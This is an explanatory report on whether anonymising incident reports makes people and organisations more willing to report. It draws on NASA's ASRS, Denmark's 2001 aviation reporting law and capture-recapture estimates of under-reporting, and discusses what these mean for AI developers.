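# Anonymised incident reports and willingness to report, from aviation, shipping and medicine to AI developers

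## What is anonymised, and how reporting is measured

Incident reporting systems collect accounts of accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) so that other people doing the same work can avoid the same failure. Airlines, shipping companies, railways and hospitals all use them, and lawmakers have begun to extend them to artificial intelligence. Before publishing anything, many of the bodies that run these systems remove the names of individuals, such as pilots or nurses, and often the name of the airline, hospital or ship as well. The theory is that those who fear exposure will report more once that fear is gone. For organisations, the question is whether removing their name from the published version makes them more willing to report.

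There is less research on anonymity in incident reporting than its popularity suggests. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine American safety-critical industries for lessons that AI regulators could use. They found plenty of literature on individuals, which repeatedly identifies fear of identification as a main reason for not reporting. They found little on anonymity for companies that are legally required to report. Of 30 articles on AI incident reporting that they coded, 21 did not discuss the reporter's anonymity. Most of what is known about anonymity therefore concerns pilots, air traffic controllers and clinicians, and applying it to firms needs further justification.

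### Three protections that often come together

Hiding a reporter's identity protects that person, usually from an employer or colleagues. Organisational anonymity means withholding the name of the company, hospital, ship or developer, which protects it from customers, journalists and competitors. Under non-punitive reporting, an authority promises not to penalise a person or organisation on the basis of their own report, but the promise does not hide the identity of either.

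A scheme can protect reporters from discipline, hide their identity from managers or hide their company's name, and each can exist without the others. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network, an initiative of governments and the aviation industry, reprints an Alaska Airlines policy under which an employee's own supervisor reads the report and knows who made the mistake. The airline promises only that it will generally not discipline anyone for it, with exceptions such as wilful disregard of safety, repeated carelessness and crime. CIRAS, a confidential scheme for British railway staff, hides the reporter's identity from managers. According to *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter on why organisations set up such systems, CIRAS investigators interview the train driver away from work, return the original form without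 copying it and type up a record with no identifying details. Managers see anonymised reports every three months. These steps hide the driver's identity, but not necessarily the railway company's name.

Other schemes combine confidentiality with limits on prosecution. In 2004 the British aviation regulator required reports by law, promised not to prosecute inadvertent breaches short of gross negligence, and let reporters who feared exposure file confidentially. New Zealand's regulator also required reports, could not normally use them for prosecution, and would remove identities on request, though few people asked. It nevertheless believed that many in the industry hesitated to report, and it blamed an aviation act that made carelessness an offence. It took this as a sign that confidential reporting was needed too, so its explanation does not show whether confidentiality or protection from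 prosecution mattered more.

GAIN lists four separate fears: sanctions from a company or regulator, criminal prosecution, civil lawsuits and public disclosure. American law has treated these separately, so an airline could be protected from publicity and still face its own reports in court. In 1996 Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, to keep voluntarily supplied safety information from the public. A rule against using airlines' routine flight data for enforcement came only in 2001. Courts differed on lawsuits. After air crashes near Cali, Colombia, and at Charlotte, one judge provisionally kept confidential safety information from the litigants and another let them have it. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law prevented reports from being used in lawsuits. This is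 a stated intention, and it concerns legal protection rather than the removal of names.

If reports rise after a regulator introduces all three protections at once, it is unclear whether anonymity caused the rise. When an organisation files the report itself, naming the company also names the reporter, and findings about employees who hide their identity from their employer apply only loosely.

### Kinds of report and kinds of scheme

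The recipient of an anonymous report never learns who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but promises not to reveal it. A de-identified report is one published with names and identifying details removed. Wei and Heim treat "anonymous" and "de-identified" as one category, but the difference matters for companies. A regulator can know which developer had an incident, question its engineers and check the repair, while the public reads a version with no name in it.

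Each arrangement has a drawback. Investigators cannot go back to an anonymous reporter with questions, and they struggle to tell true reports from spurious ones. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* points out that even asking around in a workgroup may expose the sender. Confidential reporting depends on trust in the recipient, and de-identification depends on which details remain. GAIN warns that a guarantee of confidentiality offers little protection where supervisors or co-workers can deduce who reported. Such re-identification gets easier as the number of possible sources shrinks. This is a problem for frontier AI, the building of the most capable general-purpose models, because the industry has few members.

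Schemes can also be mandatory or voluntary. A government can penalise failure to report under a mandatory scheme, but not under a voluntary one. Mandatory schemes generally cover severe harm, while near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary. GAIN notes that a duty to report small incidents is hard to enforce because many go unnoticed. When organisations report under a mandate, the systems Wei and Heim reviewed mostly disclose their identity to the recipient, and sometimes to the public. Studies that compare anonymous with named schemes therefore often also compare voluntary schemes with mandatory ones, and near misses with serious accidents.

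A report that an organisation submits differs from an investigation that an authority publishes. Investigators of an air crash already know that it happened, so naming the airline in their findings cannot stop it from revealing that crash, though it might make the airline less willing to report a later, smaller event. Evidence from investigations that name the organisation is therefore only indirectly relevant to willingness to report.

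### Why a count of reports is not enough

Claims that a scheme has made people more willing to report usually start from a rising count of reports. That count is the number of events multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the share of events that organisations report, and both are unknown. Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports one year and 60 the next. Safety may have worsened, with events rising from 100 to 200 while organisations reported 30% throughout. The counts would be the same if there had been 100 events in both years and organisations had become more willing to report, raising the rate from 30% to 60%.

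The reporting form can also affect how many accidents get recorded. GAIN cites research that identifies its design as a key factor, because people do not start a long form or do not finish it. Publicity and the rewards that reporters expect also affect the count. Incentives can reduce reporting too. Offshore oil companies that paid bonuses for avoiding lost-time injuries gave their crews a reason to conceal accidents. If a regulator shortens its form in the same month as it stops publishing names, it will not know which change affected reporting.

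*Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives an example of the ambiguity from American railways between 1997 and 2000. Direct employees on duty suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, or 284 injuries per death. Contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or 47 per death (the chapter prints 77, which its own counts do not support). The lower ratio may be because contractors do more dangerous work, so their accidents kill more often. It may also be because they are more reluctant to report injuries, which are much easier to leave out of the record than deaths.

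### Estimating the reporting rate from two databases

Calculating the reporting rate requires an estimate of how many events nobody reported. The usual method is capture-recapture, which was developed for counting animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, nets a second batch and counts how many are marked to estimate the whole population. For incidents, researchers use two overlapping databases instead of two catches.

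Let n1 be the number of events in the first database, n2 the number in the second, m the number in both, and N the unknown total. If the databases are independent, the first should contain the same share of the second database's events as it does of all events. So m / n2 = n1 / N, and therefore

N = n1 × n2 / m.

If one database has records of 60 events, another has records of 50, and 30 events are in both, then the first database holds 60% of the second's events. If it also holds 60% of all events, about 100 occurred. The two databases together contain 80 different events, so about 20 are in neither.

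With numbers this small, the estimate is imprecise. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of how completely two sources recorded cases of that disease, uses a small-sample version of the formula, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, with a confidence interval. This version gives a total of 99 for the same figures, with a 95% interval from about 84 to 115. The first database's reporting rate could therefore be anywhere from 52% to 71%, and a before-and-after comparison on this scale would detect only large changes.

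Hassel (2010), in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, sets out four conditions for the method: independent sources, a closed population of events, no false matches and no missed matches. The weak point is independence, which means that reporting to one source does not influence the chance of a report to the other (*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*). In Bohol, two official registers of deaths depended so heavily on each other that the researchers merged them and compared the result with church records.

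Most failures of independence make the method underestimate the total number of events. An accident covered in the newspapers is likely to be recorded in both databases, and officials pass cases to one another. If this raises the overlap in the example from 30 to 40, the formula gives 75 events instead of 100, and the first database's apparent reporting rate rises from 60% to 80% although nobody has become more willing to report. Hassel, who used the method to estimate that about half of ship accidents went unreported, therefore treats the estimated total as a lower limit and the reporting rate as an upper limit. If the databases tend to record different events, the formula overestimates the total instead. Researchers cannot tell from two databases alone how dependent they are, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of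 studies that used French health records, strongly recommends using at least three.

Norwegian data show how the method works in practice. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) covers deaths from injuries at work on land between 2000 and 2003, which employers were legally required to report to the Labour Inspection Authority. The authority's register listed 171 deaths, the national register of causes of death listed 141, and 98 were in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 246. The researchers linked four registers by personal identity number and also found 246 different deaths. The exact match is partly luck, since applying the formula to the authority's register and the public compensation register gives 265, and any death missing from all four registers would remain uncounted. Even so, the authority had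 recorded at most 70% of the deaths, although Norway is a rich country with good records and a reporting law.

The authority missed deaths in road traffic, in health and social services and in the military, and these gaps could as easily come from confusion about who should notify whom as from fear of publicity. Hassel likewise lists oversight and ignorance of local procedures among the causes of under-reporting at sea, along with companies' fear for their reputation, which is the only one of the three that anonymity can help with.

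Anonymisation can also hinder measurement, because matching records requires identifying details. Hassel had to leave out Japan's accident records because they lacked ship identification numbers, and could not match an insurers' database that released only anonymised figures. Near misses are even harder to match, because an event that harmed nobody is seldom recorded in a second database.

### When removing the name could change the decision

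A small model helps to separate fear of exposure from the other reasons for silence. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no study. An organisation that knows of an incident does better by reporting it if

b − c − qL > −d(L + P).

Here b is the benefit of reporting, such as advice or lessons from others, and c is the effort. L is the loss if the public ties the incident to the organisation, and q is the chance that this happens after a report. If the organisation stays silent, the incident may still come out, with chance d, and the organisation suffers L plus P, the extra loss from having concealed it. A report does not stop other leaks, so q is at least d. In this example, b = 1, L = 50 and P = 20.

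| Situation | c | q | d | Value of reporting | Value of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named report, incident unlikely to surface | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | −51 | −1.4 | Silence |
| De-identified report, same incident | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −2 | −1.4 | Silence |
| De-identified report, shorter form | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −1 | −1.4 | Report |
| Named report, incident likely to surface | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | −51 | −63 | Report |

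In the second row, de-identification removes nearly all of the cost, but the organisation still does not report. At best, de-identification lowers q to d. L then cancels out, and the organisation reports only if the effort of filing, c, is less than b + dP, which is 1.4 with these numbers.

De-identification can reduce the expected loss by at most (1 − d)L, which is 49 when the incident would probably have stayed hidden and 5 when it would probably have come out. At c = 2, a named report carries a smaller expected loss than silence once d passes about 73%. If the authority waives fines for those who report, and fines make up 30 of the 50 units of loss, that threshold falls to 30%. Even then, a named report of a well-hidden incident carries an expected loss of 21, against 1.4 for silence. Punishing concealment does little by itself when detection is rare, because at d = 0.02, P would have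 to exceed 2,500 before a named report became the better choice.

The model leaves out a good deal, including disagreements inside the organisation and the possibility that the public forgives a company that comes forward. But it does show that even a small risk of being identified can stop an organisation from reporting. With the shorter form and d = 0.02, the organisation reports only while q stays below 2.8%, so it stops reporting if readers can identify the company behind one report in ten.

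## NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. The system collects voluntary reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics about things that went wrong in flight or on the ground, including their own mistakes. NASA keeps reporters' identities from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise them, and removes the airline's name before publishing anything. Britain, Canada and Brazil later set up schemes on the same model.

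### Why NASA runs it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper from about 2002, the United pilots reported the near miss to their company, which warned its own pilots but had no means of warning those at other airlines.

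The FAA opened a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and promised, with some exceptions, not to discipline people who reported in time. Most aviation organisations opposed it anyway. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal history of the scheme, traces the hostility partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied data for that study believed the FAA had manipulated some of it and left some out. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wanted a third party to process the reports, according to an FAA chronology reposted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

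The FAA then turned to NASA, which could not fine pilots or suspend their licences and already had researchers in California studying human error in flying. NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for most of the work, but NASA pays for the director. NASA (2017) presents this arrangement as a safeguard of the system's independence.

The aviation organisations would not recommend the new system to their members until the FAA agreed to keep all references to individual airlines and to the make and model of aircraft out of the database. Eisenbraun calls these changes minor, but they are the origin of organisational anonymity in ASRS. He names groups that represented pilots, controllers, business-aircraft operators and consumers, but no association of airlines, so it is unclear whether the airlines themselves had asked for the protection.

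### One report, from filing to publication

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, descends below her assigned altitude and lands safely. She fills in a NASA form, on paper or online. The top of the form is an identification strip with her name, address, telephone number and the date of the event.

NASA stamps each report with the date of receipt, and two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice with the reporter's name attached. If it describes an accident, which in American law means serious injury or substantial damage, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board, also with the name attached. NASA does not otherwise pass on a reporter's identity. If a report points to an urgent hazard, such as misleading runway markings, NASA sends a de-identified version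 to whoever can fix it.

An analyst may call the pilot to ask what she saw or why she acted as she did. According to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports in 1979 needed such a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.

NASA then returns the stamped strip to the pilot and keeps no record of her identity, so it cannot disclose who she is if someone asks. If the FAA later investigates her, she can use the strip to prove that she reported in time.

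Analysts then replace the names of people and companies, along with aircraft names and numbers, with substitutes, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* by Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996. They also combine several reports of the same event into one record. They select some reports for full analysis and publication in the online database, and NASA destroys the originals. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* records no breach of confidentiality in more than 30 years of NASA management.

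### The waiver and its limits

Reynard separates two promises that pilots tend to confuse. One is that the FAA will not use a NASA report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against anyone. The FAA made this a regulation in 1979. The other is the waiver of penalties, which applies even when the FAA learns of the violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar.

Under the current waiver the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

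- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have done.

The original waiver was much broader. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), a single report filed within five days protected everyone involved in the incident, whether or not they had reported it. The scheme excluded accidents and crimes from the start. In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could still act on evidence it had obtained independently.

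In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver and keep only confidentiality. He told a congressional subcommittee that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He also complained that one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. John Burton, the subcommittee's chairman, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

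Pilots' and controllers' organisations insisted that the waiver was vital. NASA's figures showed that only about 3% of reports matched an incident that the FAA was asking about. This does not settle how much the waiver mattered because, as Eisenbraun points out, people often cannot tell when they file a report whether they have broken a rule. Some of those who filed the other 97% may have wanted protection that they turned out not to need.

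Bond settled for the narrower waiver, which took effect on 1 July 1979 and protected only people who filed their own reports. Looking back in about 1995, Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but that the ban on using reports as evidence was essential. NASA had no power over penalties and treated the waiver as a matter between the FAA and the industry, so Reynard was speaking as an informed observer who had not tested the idea.

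### What the growth in reports proves

The number of reports has risen about twentyfold since the 1970s. The figures below come from an early NASA summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*; Eisenbraun; *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997); Werfelman and Paylor (2007), in *Keys to Safety Culture*; and NASA's briefing and newsletter.

| Period | Reports received |
|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 |
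| 1976–1979 | More than 5,000 a year |
| About 1997 | 32,000 a year |
| September 2006 – February 2007 | 20,805 in six months |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2015–2018 | Between 91,970 and 99,010 a year |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2021–2022 | 85,541, then 95,509 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 in one month |

NASA's system had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's newsletter CALLBACK in *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

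Much of this growth has little to do with anonymity. Air traffic increased, though by far less than twentyfold, and the number of reports closely follows the amount of flying. Reports fell 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Online forms also made filing quicker. Airlines began forwarding reports from their own programmes to NASA electronically, so a pilot who reports to her company may now add to NASA's count without writing a second report.

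The 1979 change to the waiver may also have inflated the count. Once each person needed a separate report to be protected, two pilots and a controller involved in one incident had reason to send three. Eisenbraun predicted this at the time. NASA had received about 17,000 reports by 1979 and about 297,000 by around 1995, an average of roughly 18,000 a year between those dates, compared with 5,000 a year before. Narrowing the waiver did not stop people from reporting, but the number of incidents reported may have grown less than the number of reports.

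The most useful comparison is between the FAA's 1975 programme and NASA's 1976 programme. Both offered immunity, but Eisenbraun reports that the volume of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. The programmes differed in who received the reports, whether the database named airlines, and whether pilots' and controllers' organisations told their members to take part. Eisenbraun treats the increase as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical, but it is better evidence for an independent recipient. The increase cannot show how much removing the airlines' names contributed, though removing them may have helped win over the organisations.

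An older FAA scheme suggests that penalties matter too. Between 1968 and 1971 the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft, at first with immunity. According to testimony that Eisenbraun cites, reports fell dramatically once the FAA withdrew the immunity, and the FAA abandoned the scheme. Eisenbraun gives no counts, and the witnesses were opposing Bond's plan. The FAA also received those reports itself, so without immunity, reporters were writing directly to the agency that could punish them. Losing immunity might have mattered less if the reports had gone through NASA.

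Confidentiality alone cannot explain why pilots' reports grew so much more than air traffic controllers', since both groups have had the same confidentiality from the beginning. Controllers sent 44.5% of the first 14,000 or so reports and pilots sent 47.5%, but in the six months to February 2007 controllers sent only 6%. By these figures, controllers' reports rose from roughly 180 a month to 213, while pilots' rose from roughly 190 to about 3,000. The waiver may be worth more to pilots, and by then their airlines had reporting programmes, which most controllers still lacked.

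Controllers did care who received their reports, though. The FAA employs them, and in 2007 it also ran a confidential hotline for its air traffic staff. Werfelman and Paylor report that the hotline received up to three reports a week. In the same period, NASA received about 49 a week from controllers. The two channels differ in scope, and only NASA's came with a waiver, but trust plausibly explains part of the gap. In a 2006 survey of the FAA's air traffic staff, 9.3% said they trusted the agency's management.

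All of this evidence concerns individuals. Airlines do not decide whether their pilots write to NASA, and NASA has never published reports with airline names for comparison. The United States has no counterpart to Denmark, which made aviation reports public in 1997 and secret by law from 2001.

### The airlines' own programmes

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline, its employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement that lets employees report mistakes to the company. The FAA limits its penalties, and most agreements also protect the employee from company discipline. The company sees the reports, so unlike NASA, it can retrain a crew or change a procedure.

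The drawback, according to a NASA paper from about 2002, is that an airline may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or puts it at a disadvantage to competitors. Unless the airline shares its reports, the rest of the industry learns nothing from them, as happened with United's warning in 1974. NASA was arguing for its own system, but it also said that most ASAP programmes supported sharing their data with it.

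American law deals with this fear by restricting publication. The FAA extended the 1996 protection for voluntarily supplied safety information to ASAP reports, and in 2012 Congress exempted those reports and airlines' voluntarily submitted flight data from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption does not cover de-identified information. It restricts what the FAA may give to the public and does not by itself keep an airline's records out of a lawsuit.

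Around 2008, ASAP agreements for pilots lapsed at several airlines, including American Airlines, Delta and Comair, after managements and unions disagreed about how much the programme should protect pilots from company discipline. The rules on publishing airlines' names had not changed, so the lapses are evidence of how much protection from punishment mattered to the people who report.

ASAP report counts are poor evidence of how much reporting fell, because a programme's count drops to zero when it closes, however willing its pilots are to report. A better measure would be whether those pilots reported to NASA instead, but NASA does not break down its published totals by airline, because of a rule that protects the airlines.

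In 2007 the FAA and the industry began pooling data from many airlines in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and combines ASAP reports with recordings from aircraft. An airline can compare itself with the industry but cannot look up a named competitor. The 2012 law also covers the analyses that ASIAS produces. Most large American airlines joined. Their participation is closer to a measure of organisational willingness to report than anything in ASRS, because the companies chose to hand over their own records. But the programme offered them de-identification, legal secrecy and a promise that the FAA would not use the data for enforcement, so one cannot tell from their participation which of these persuaded them.

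### The NASA survey that officials withheld

A count of voluntary reports cannot show how often things go wrong, so NASA set up the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a telephone survey of pilots. Interviewers asked a random sample how many hours they had recently flown and how many near collisions, bird strikes and other events they had experienced. Dividing events by hours gives a rate that does not depend on whether pilots chose to file reports, though it depends on their memory and honesty. NASA conducted more than 20,000 interviews between 2001 and 2004.

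When the Associated Press requested the results under the Freedom of Information Act, NASA refused. One reason it gave in 2007 was that publication could damage public confidence in the airlines and their commercial interests. Yet NASA had designed the survey to produce industry-wide rates, not to rank airlines. Leaving out company names does not ease this fear, because bad news about flying in general can hurt every airline.

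Members of the House science committee and researchers who had designed the survey objected at a hearing that October. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, disowned the commercial argument and promised to release the data, though he doubted their quality. NASA published survey responses on 31 December 2007, after removing details that might identify individual pilots. In 2009 a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, advised against using the published data to calculate rates or trends, citing faults in the survey and the missing detail.

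Pilots did not visibly stop reporting to NASA after the survey was released. ASRS was receiving reports at a rate of about 42,000 a year in the winter before the dispute and received 90,100 in 2014. But the survey named neither pilots nor airlines, so its release was a weak test of how publicity affects reporting. The FAA went further in 2009 and published its bird-strike records without removing the names.

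## Denmark: reports made public in 1997, secret by law from 2001

In 1997 the freedom-of-information act forced Denmark's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration, to disclose the contents of its incident reports. It received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001 parliament made the reports secret, banned prosecutions based on a person's own report and made reporting compulsory. The number of reports then rose.

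### What became public in 1997

The regulator's director of quality and analysis described these events at a conference in Mexico City. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) says that aircraft operators criticised the regulator for the disclosure. Denmark's accident investigators, a separate public body, stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. The investigators had no customers to lose, so commercial harm was not the only reason for withholding information.

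Christensen does not say whether the disclosed reports identified airlines, individuals or both. Other accounts suggest that the public could identify at least some airlines. Under the old system, pilots who filed reports could be prosecuted and their reports could be released to the press, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference. In the Danish parliament's first debate on the new law (Folketinget, 2001), left-wing member Margrete Auken said that at least some of the bill's examples of reportable events were incidents at the airline SAS that the press had already covered. None of these accounts mentions a newspaper naming a pilot, though colleagues could probably use a date and a route to work out who had been flying.

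The fall between 1996 and 1998 is fairly good evidence that publicity discouraged reporting. If people had remained as willing to report, the number of reportable events would have had to halve in two years. But Christensen gives only the ratio, with no figures for other years, so 1996 may have been unusually high. Publicity was also not the only deterrent, because reporters had no immunity at the time and a pilot whose mistake appeared in a newspaper could expect prosecutors to learn of it.

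### The case for a new law

Air traffic controllers brought the matter to parliament. Naviair, which employs all of Denmark's controllers, describes how this happened in an appendix to *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), a guide from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. In 2000 a prime-time television interviewer asked the head of the controllers' association why Denmark had far fewer reports than Sweden, which had about the same amount of civil traffic. She said her members were not reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. They feared punishment and disclosure. Controllers had already been prosecuted for such incidents, and the press was pursuing certain airlines over safety. Naviair does not say how Sweden dealt with publicity or prosecution, so the comparison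 suggests under-reporting in Denmark but does not show its cause.

The government explained its reasoning in the notes to the bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000). Minor irregularities typically stay undiscovered unless the person involved reports them, so a penalty for silence would not be enough. The European Convention on Human Rights also limits a state's power to make people report their own offences and then punish them for what they reveal. Compulsory reporting therefore needed some form of immunity. The government also proposed secrecy because the regulator had received fewer reports when people's mistakes became public. The regulator judged that reports would rise enough only if the law provided both immunity and confidentiality.

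Most of this argument concerns individuals, but Klaus Kjær of the Danish People's Party described a commercial motive in the debate. He said there had been some reluctance to report collisions between aircraft and birds, for fear of harming the sale of Copenhagen Airport. He offered no figures. He hoped the new system would bring in more of these reports.

### The law, clause by clause

Parliament passed the law unanimously in May 2001, and the new reporting system began on 15 August. The law's main provisions are in two new sections of the aviation act, printed in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001).

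The first provision allows the transport minister to make reporting compulsory for crew, controllers, companies, their employees and aircraft owners. It covers irregularities that matter for safety but have not led to what Danish law classes as an accident or an incident. Those more serious events still go to the accident investigators. Those who fail to report can be fined.

The second makes it a crime for the regulator's staff, and any experts they call in, to disclose the reported information to outsiders. They may share it with foreign authorities and international organisations under certain conditions. According to the notes to the bill, nobody can obtain the reports under the freedom-of-information act. Because the secrecy covers the information as well as the reporter's name, it protects both the airline and the pilot.

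Auken objected to this. She accepted that pilots needed protection, but suggested releasing reports with personal names and dates removed. Readers would probably still recognise the company, which she thought acceptable. She also wanted the public to be able to check on the regulator. Parliament did not adopt her compromise, which would have tested whether anonymity for individuals was enough to keep people reporting.

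The third provision, which parliament added to the original bill before the final vote, requires the regulator to publish reports on the information it receives. The law does not say how often. Naviair describes de-identified statistics published twice a year, while Christensen describes one anonymised report a year, which was mainly statistics at first and included more analysis from 2004.

The last provision protects people who report an irregularity from punishment for it, but only under listed parts of aviation law. It covers only those who file a report themselves. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller must report it too to be protected, within 72 hours according to Naviair. SAS asked the minister to spare people who had not known of the duty to report, and the controllers' association wanted the immunity extended to unintentional errors it did not cover. He refused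 both requests.

### The number of reports after 2001

The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002. By late March 2007 it had received 20,722 in all, an average of about 3,700 a year. Controllers' reports were 24% of the 2002 total, or about 870, and flight reports, which cover operational problems in the air, were 69%. These are the before-and-after comparisons that the regulator and Naviair published:

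| What they counted | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Flight reports to the regulator | No figure given | More than 75% higher, August 2001 – July 2003 |
| Controllers' reports to Naviair, all kinds | 15 in the last year | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation reported by controllers | About 15 a year | 40–50 a year |

The rise in controllers' reports from 15 to 980, a standard example of what confidentiality can do, greatly overstates the change. Before 2001, controllers reported only losses of separation. The new rules added many other events, such as equipment failures and aircraft departing from their clearances. Naviair warns that the two totals are not comparable and prefers the figures for losses of separation, which controllers already had to report and had been punished for. On that measure, reporting roughly tripled. Even this comparison may not be exact,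 because Naviair's current category includes some runway incursions, and it is unclear whether the earlier one did.

All the controllers' figures come from Naviair, so their repetition in several publications adds no independent support. GAIN takes them from an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, Naviair's head of incident investigation, and his department wrote the appendix in EUROCONTROL's guide. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, identifies his original article as *The creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*. The accounts also differ slightly on when the 40–50 losses of separation were reported. GAIN appears to place them in the first year, while EUROCONTROL's guide places them two years after the change. However, the regulator's count of about 870 controllers' reports in 2002 is consistent with Naviair's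 980 for a slightly earlier 12 months.

The increase in flight reports may have been partly a recovery. Denmark does not give the base year for its 75% increase. If the base was the low level of 1998, and if flight reports had halved along with the total, a 75% rise would have brought them to about 88% of their 1996 level. The new law would then have reversed most of the fall caused by disclosure, but not raised reporting above its earlier level, even though reporting was now compulsory.

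### What caused the rise

Secrecy, immunity and mandatory reporting all began in August 2001, so the increase cannot be attributed to any one of them. The regulator also planned to replace about 20 reporting forms with four, which would have made reporting easier. Some of the increase may also come from more than one person reporting the same event, because the immunity covered only people who filed their own reports, as the ASRS waiver did after 1979.

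Naviair also changed its own practice. It briefed every controller on the new law, and many asked whether they could trust it. Investigators who still worked as controllers handled the reports, shared their findings with the people who had filed them, and held safety briefings twice a year. According to SKYbrary, supervisors put each report in a locked compartment that only the investigators could open. The investigators would tell management who had filed a report only in cases of doubtful competence, gross negligence or substance abuse.

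Feedback of this kind may matter as much as confidentiality. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) follows an unnamed organisation with 1,400 employees for two years as it moved incident reporting from line managers to a confidential safety staff. Reports increased, although the article gives no counts. In interviews, front-line staff said the main reason was that they could now make a difference, ahead of freedom from punishment. Under the old system, they had often been quick to confess an error to a manager because a short confession closed the matter, and one admitted that he had not told the truth about what happened. Such confessions would have counted as willingness to report, although they revealed little. The study covers one organisation and relies on staff's accounts of their own motives, but it offers another explanation for the rise at Naviair.

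British figures also suggest that many people will report without special confidentiality if they trust the authority not to punish them. Britain's regulator received more than 10,000 mandatory reports a year in the mid-2000s, and reporters asked for confidential handling in only about 20 of them. The regulator limited prosecutions and kept every reporter's name out of its database, so those who didn't ask still had some protection.

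The controllers' figures are of little use as evidence about organisational anonymity. Naviair was the only employer of Danish controllers, so removing its name from published statistics could not hide which company they concerned. The law could keep a particular incident out of the newspapers, which may have mattered to Naviair's managers, but it was the individual controllers who had faced fines and suspended licences.

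Airlines had more to gain from the removal of their names, and flight reports did rise. But pilots who filed them gained immunity at the same time as their employers gained secrecy. Separating the two effects would require separate counts of reports from airlines themselves and from individual pilots, which the published totals do not give.

Publishing figures without names did not visibly discourage people from reporting. According to Naviair, the first statistics drew press attention to how unsafe Danish aviation appeared. Reporting still held up, and the busiest month, September 2003, had 444 reports. This is weak evidence that people can tolerate bad publicity for their whole industry if nobody can connect it to them, although they were also legally required to report.

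The fall in reporting after 1997 is better evidence about publicity than the rise after 2001, because Christensen mentions no change in penalties or in the duty to report around 1997. But it is a single ratio from a small country with a little over 6,000 aviation licences, and it comes from the agency that later sought the secrecy law. It also conflicts with evidence from the United States, where reports of bird strikes did not fall after the FAA published its records with names in 2009. Danish pilots had more reason to worry about publicity, because their reports could expose them to prosecution for their own mistakes.

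### The prosecutions at Schiphol

A Dutch case shows how reporting can fall when punishment is the main threat. In 1998 the pilots of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned their take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Dutch authorities prosecuted three controllers in 2000, and the court found that they were not free of blame but imposed no punishment. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon reported that controllers afterwards filed half as many incident reports, and the head of the Dutch air traffic agency told him, "We are still suffering because of it."

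The agency gave no counts in these press accounts, and it had an interest in legal protection for its staff. But the fall appears to have been local, because a Eurocontrol safety official quoted in Flight International in 2004 had seen no similar drop across Europe.

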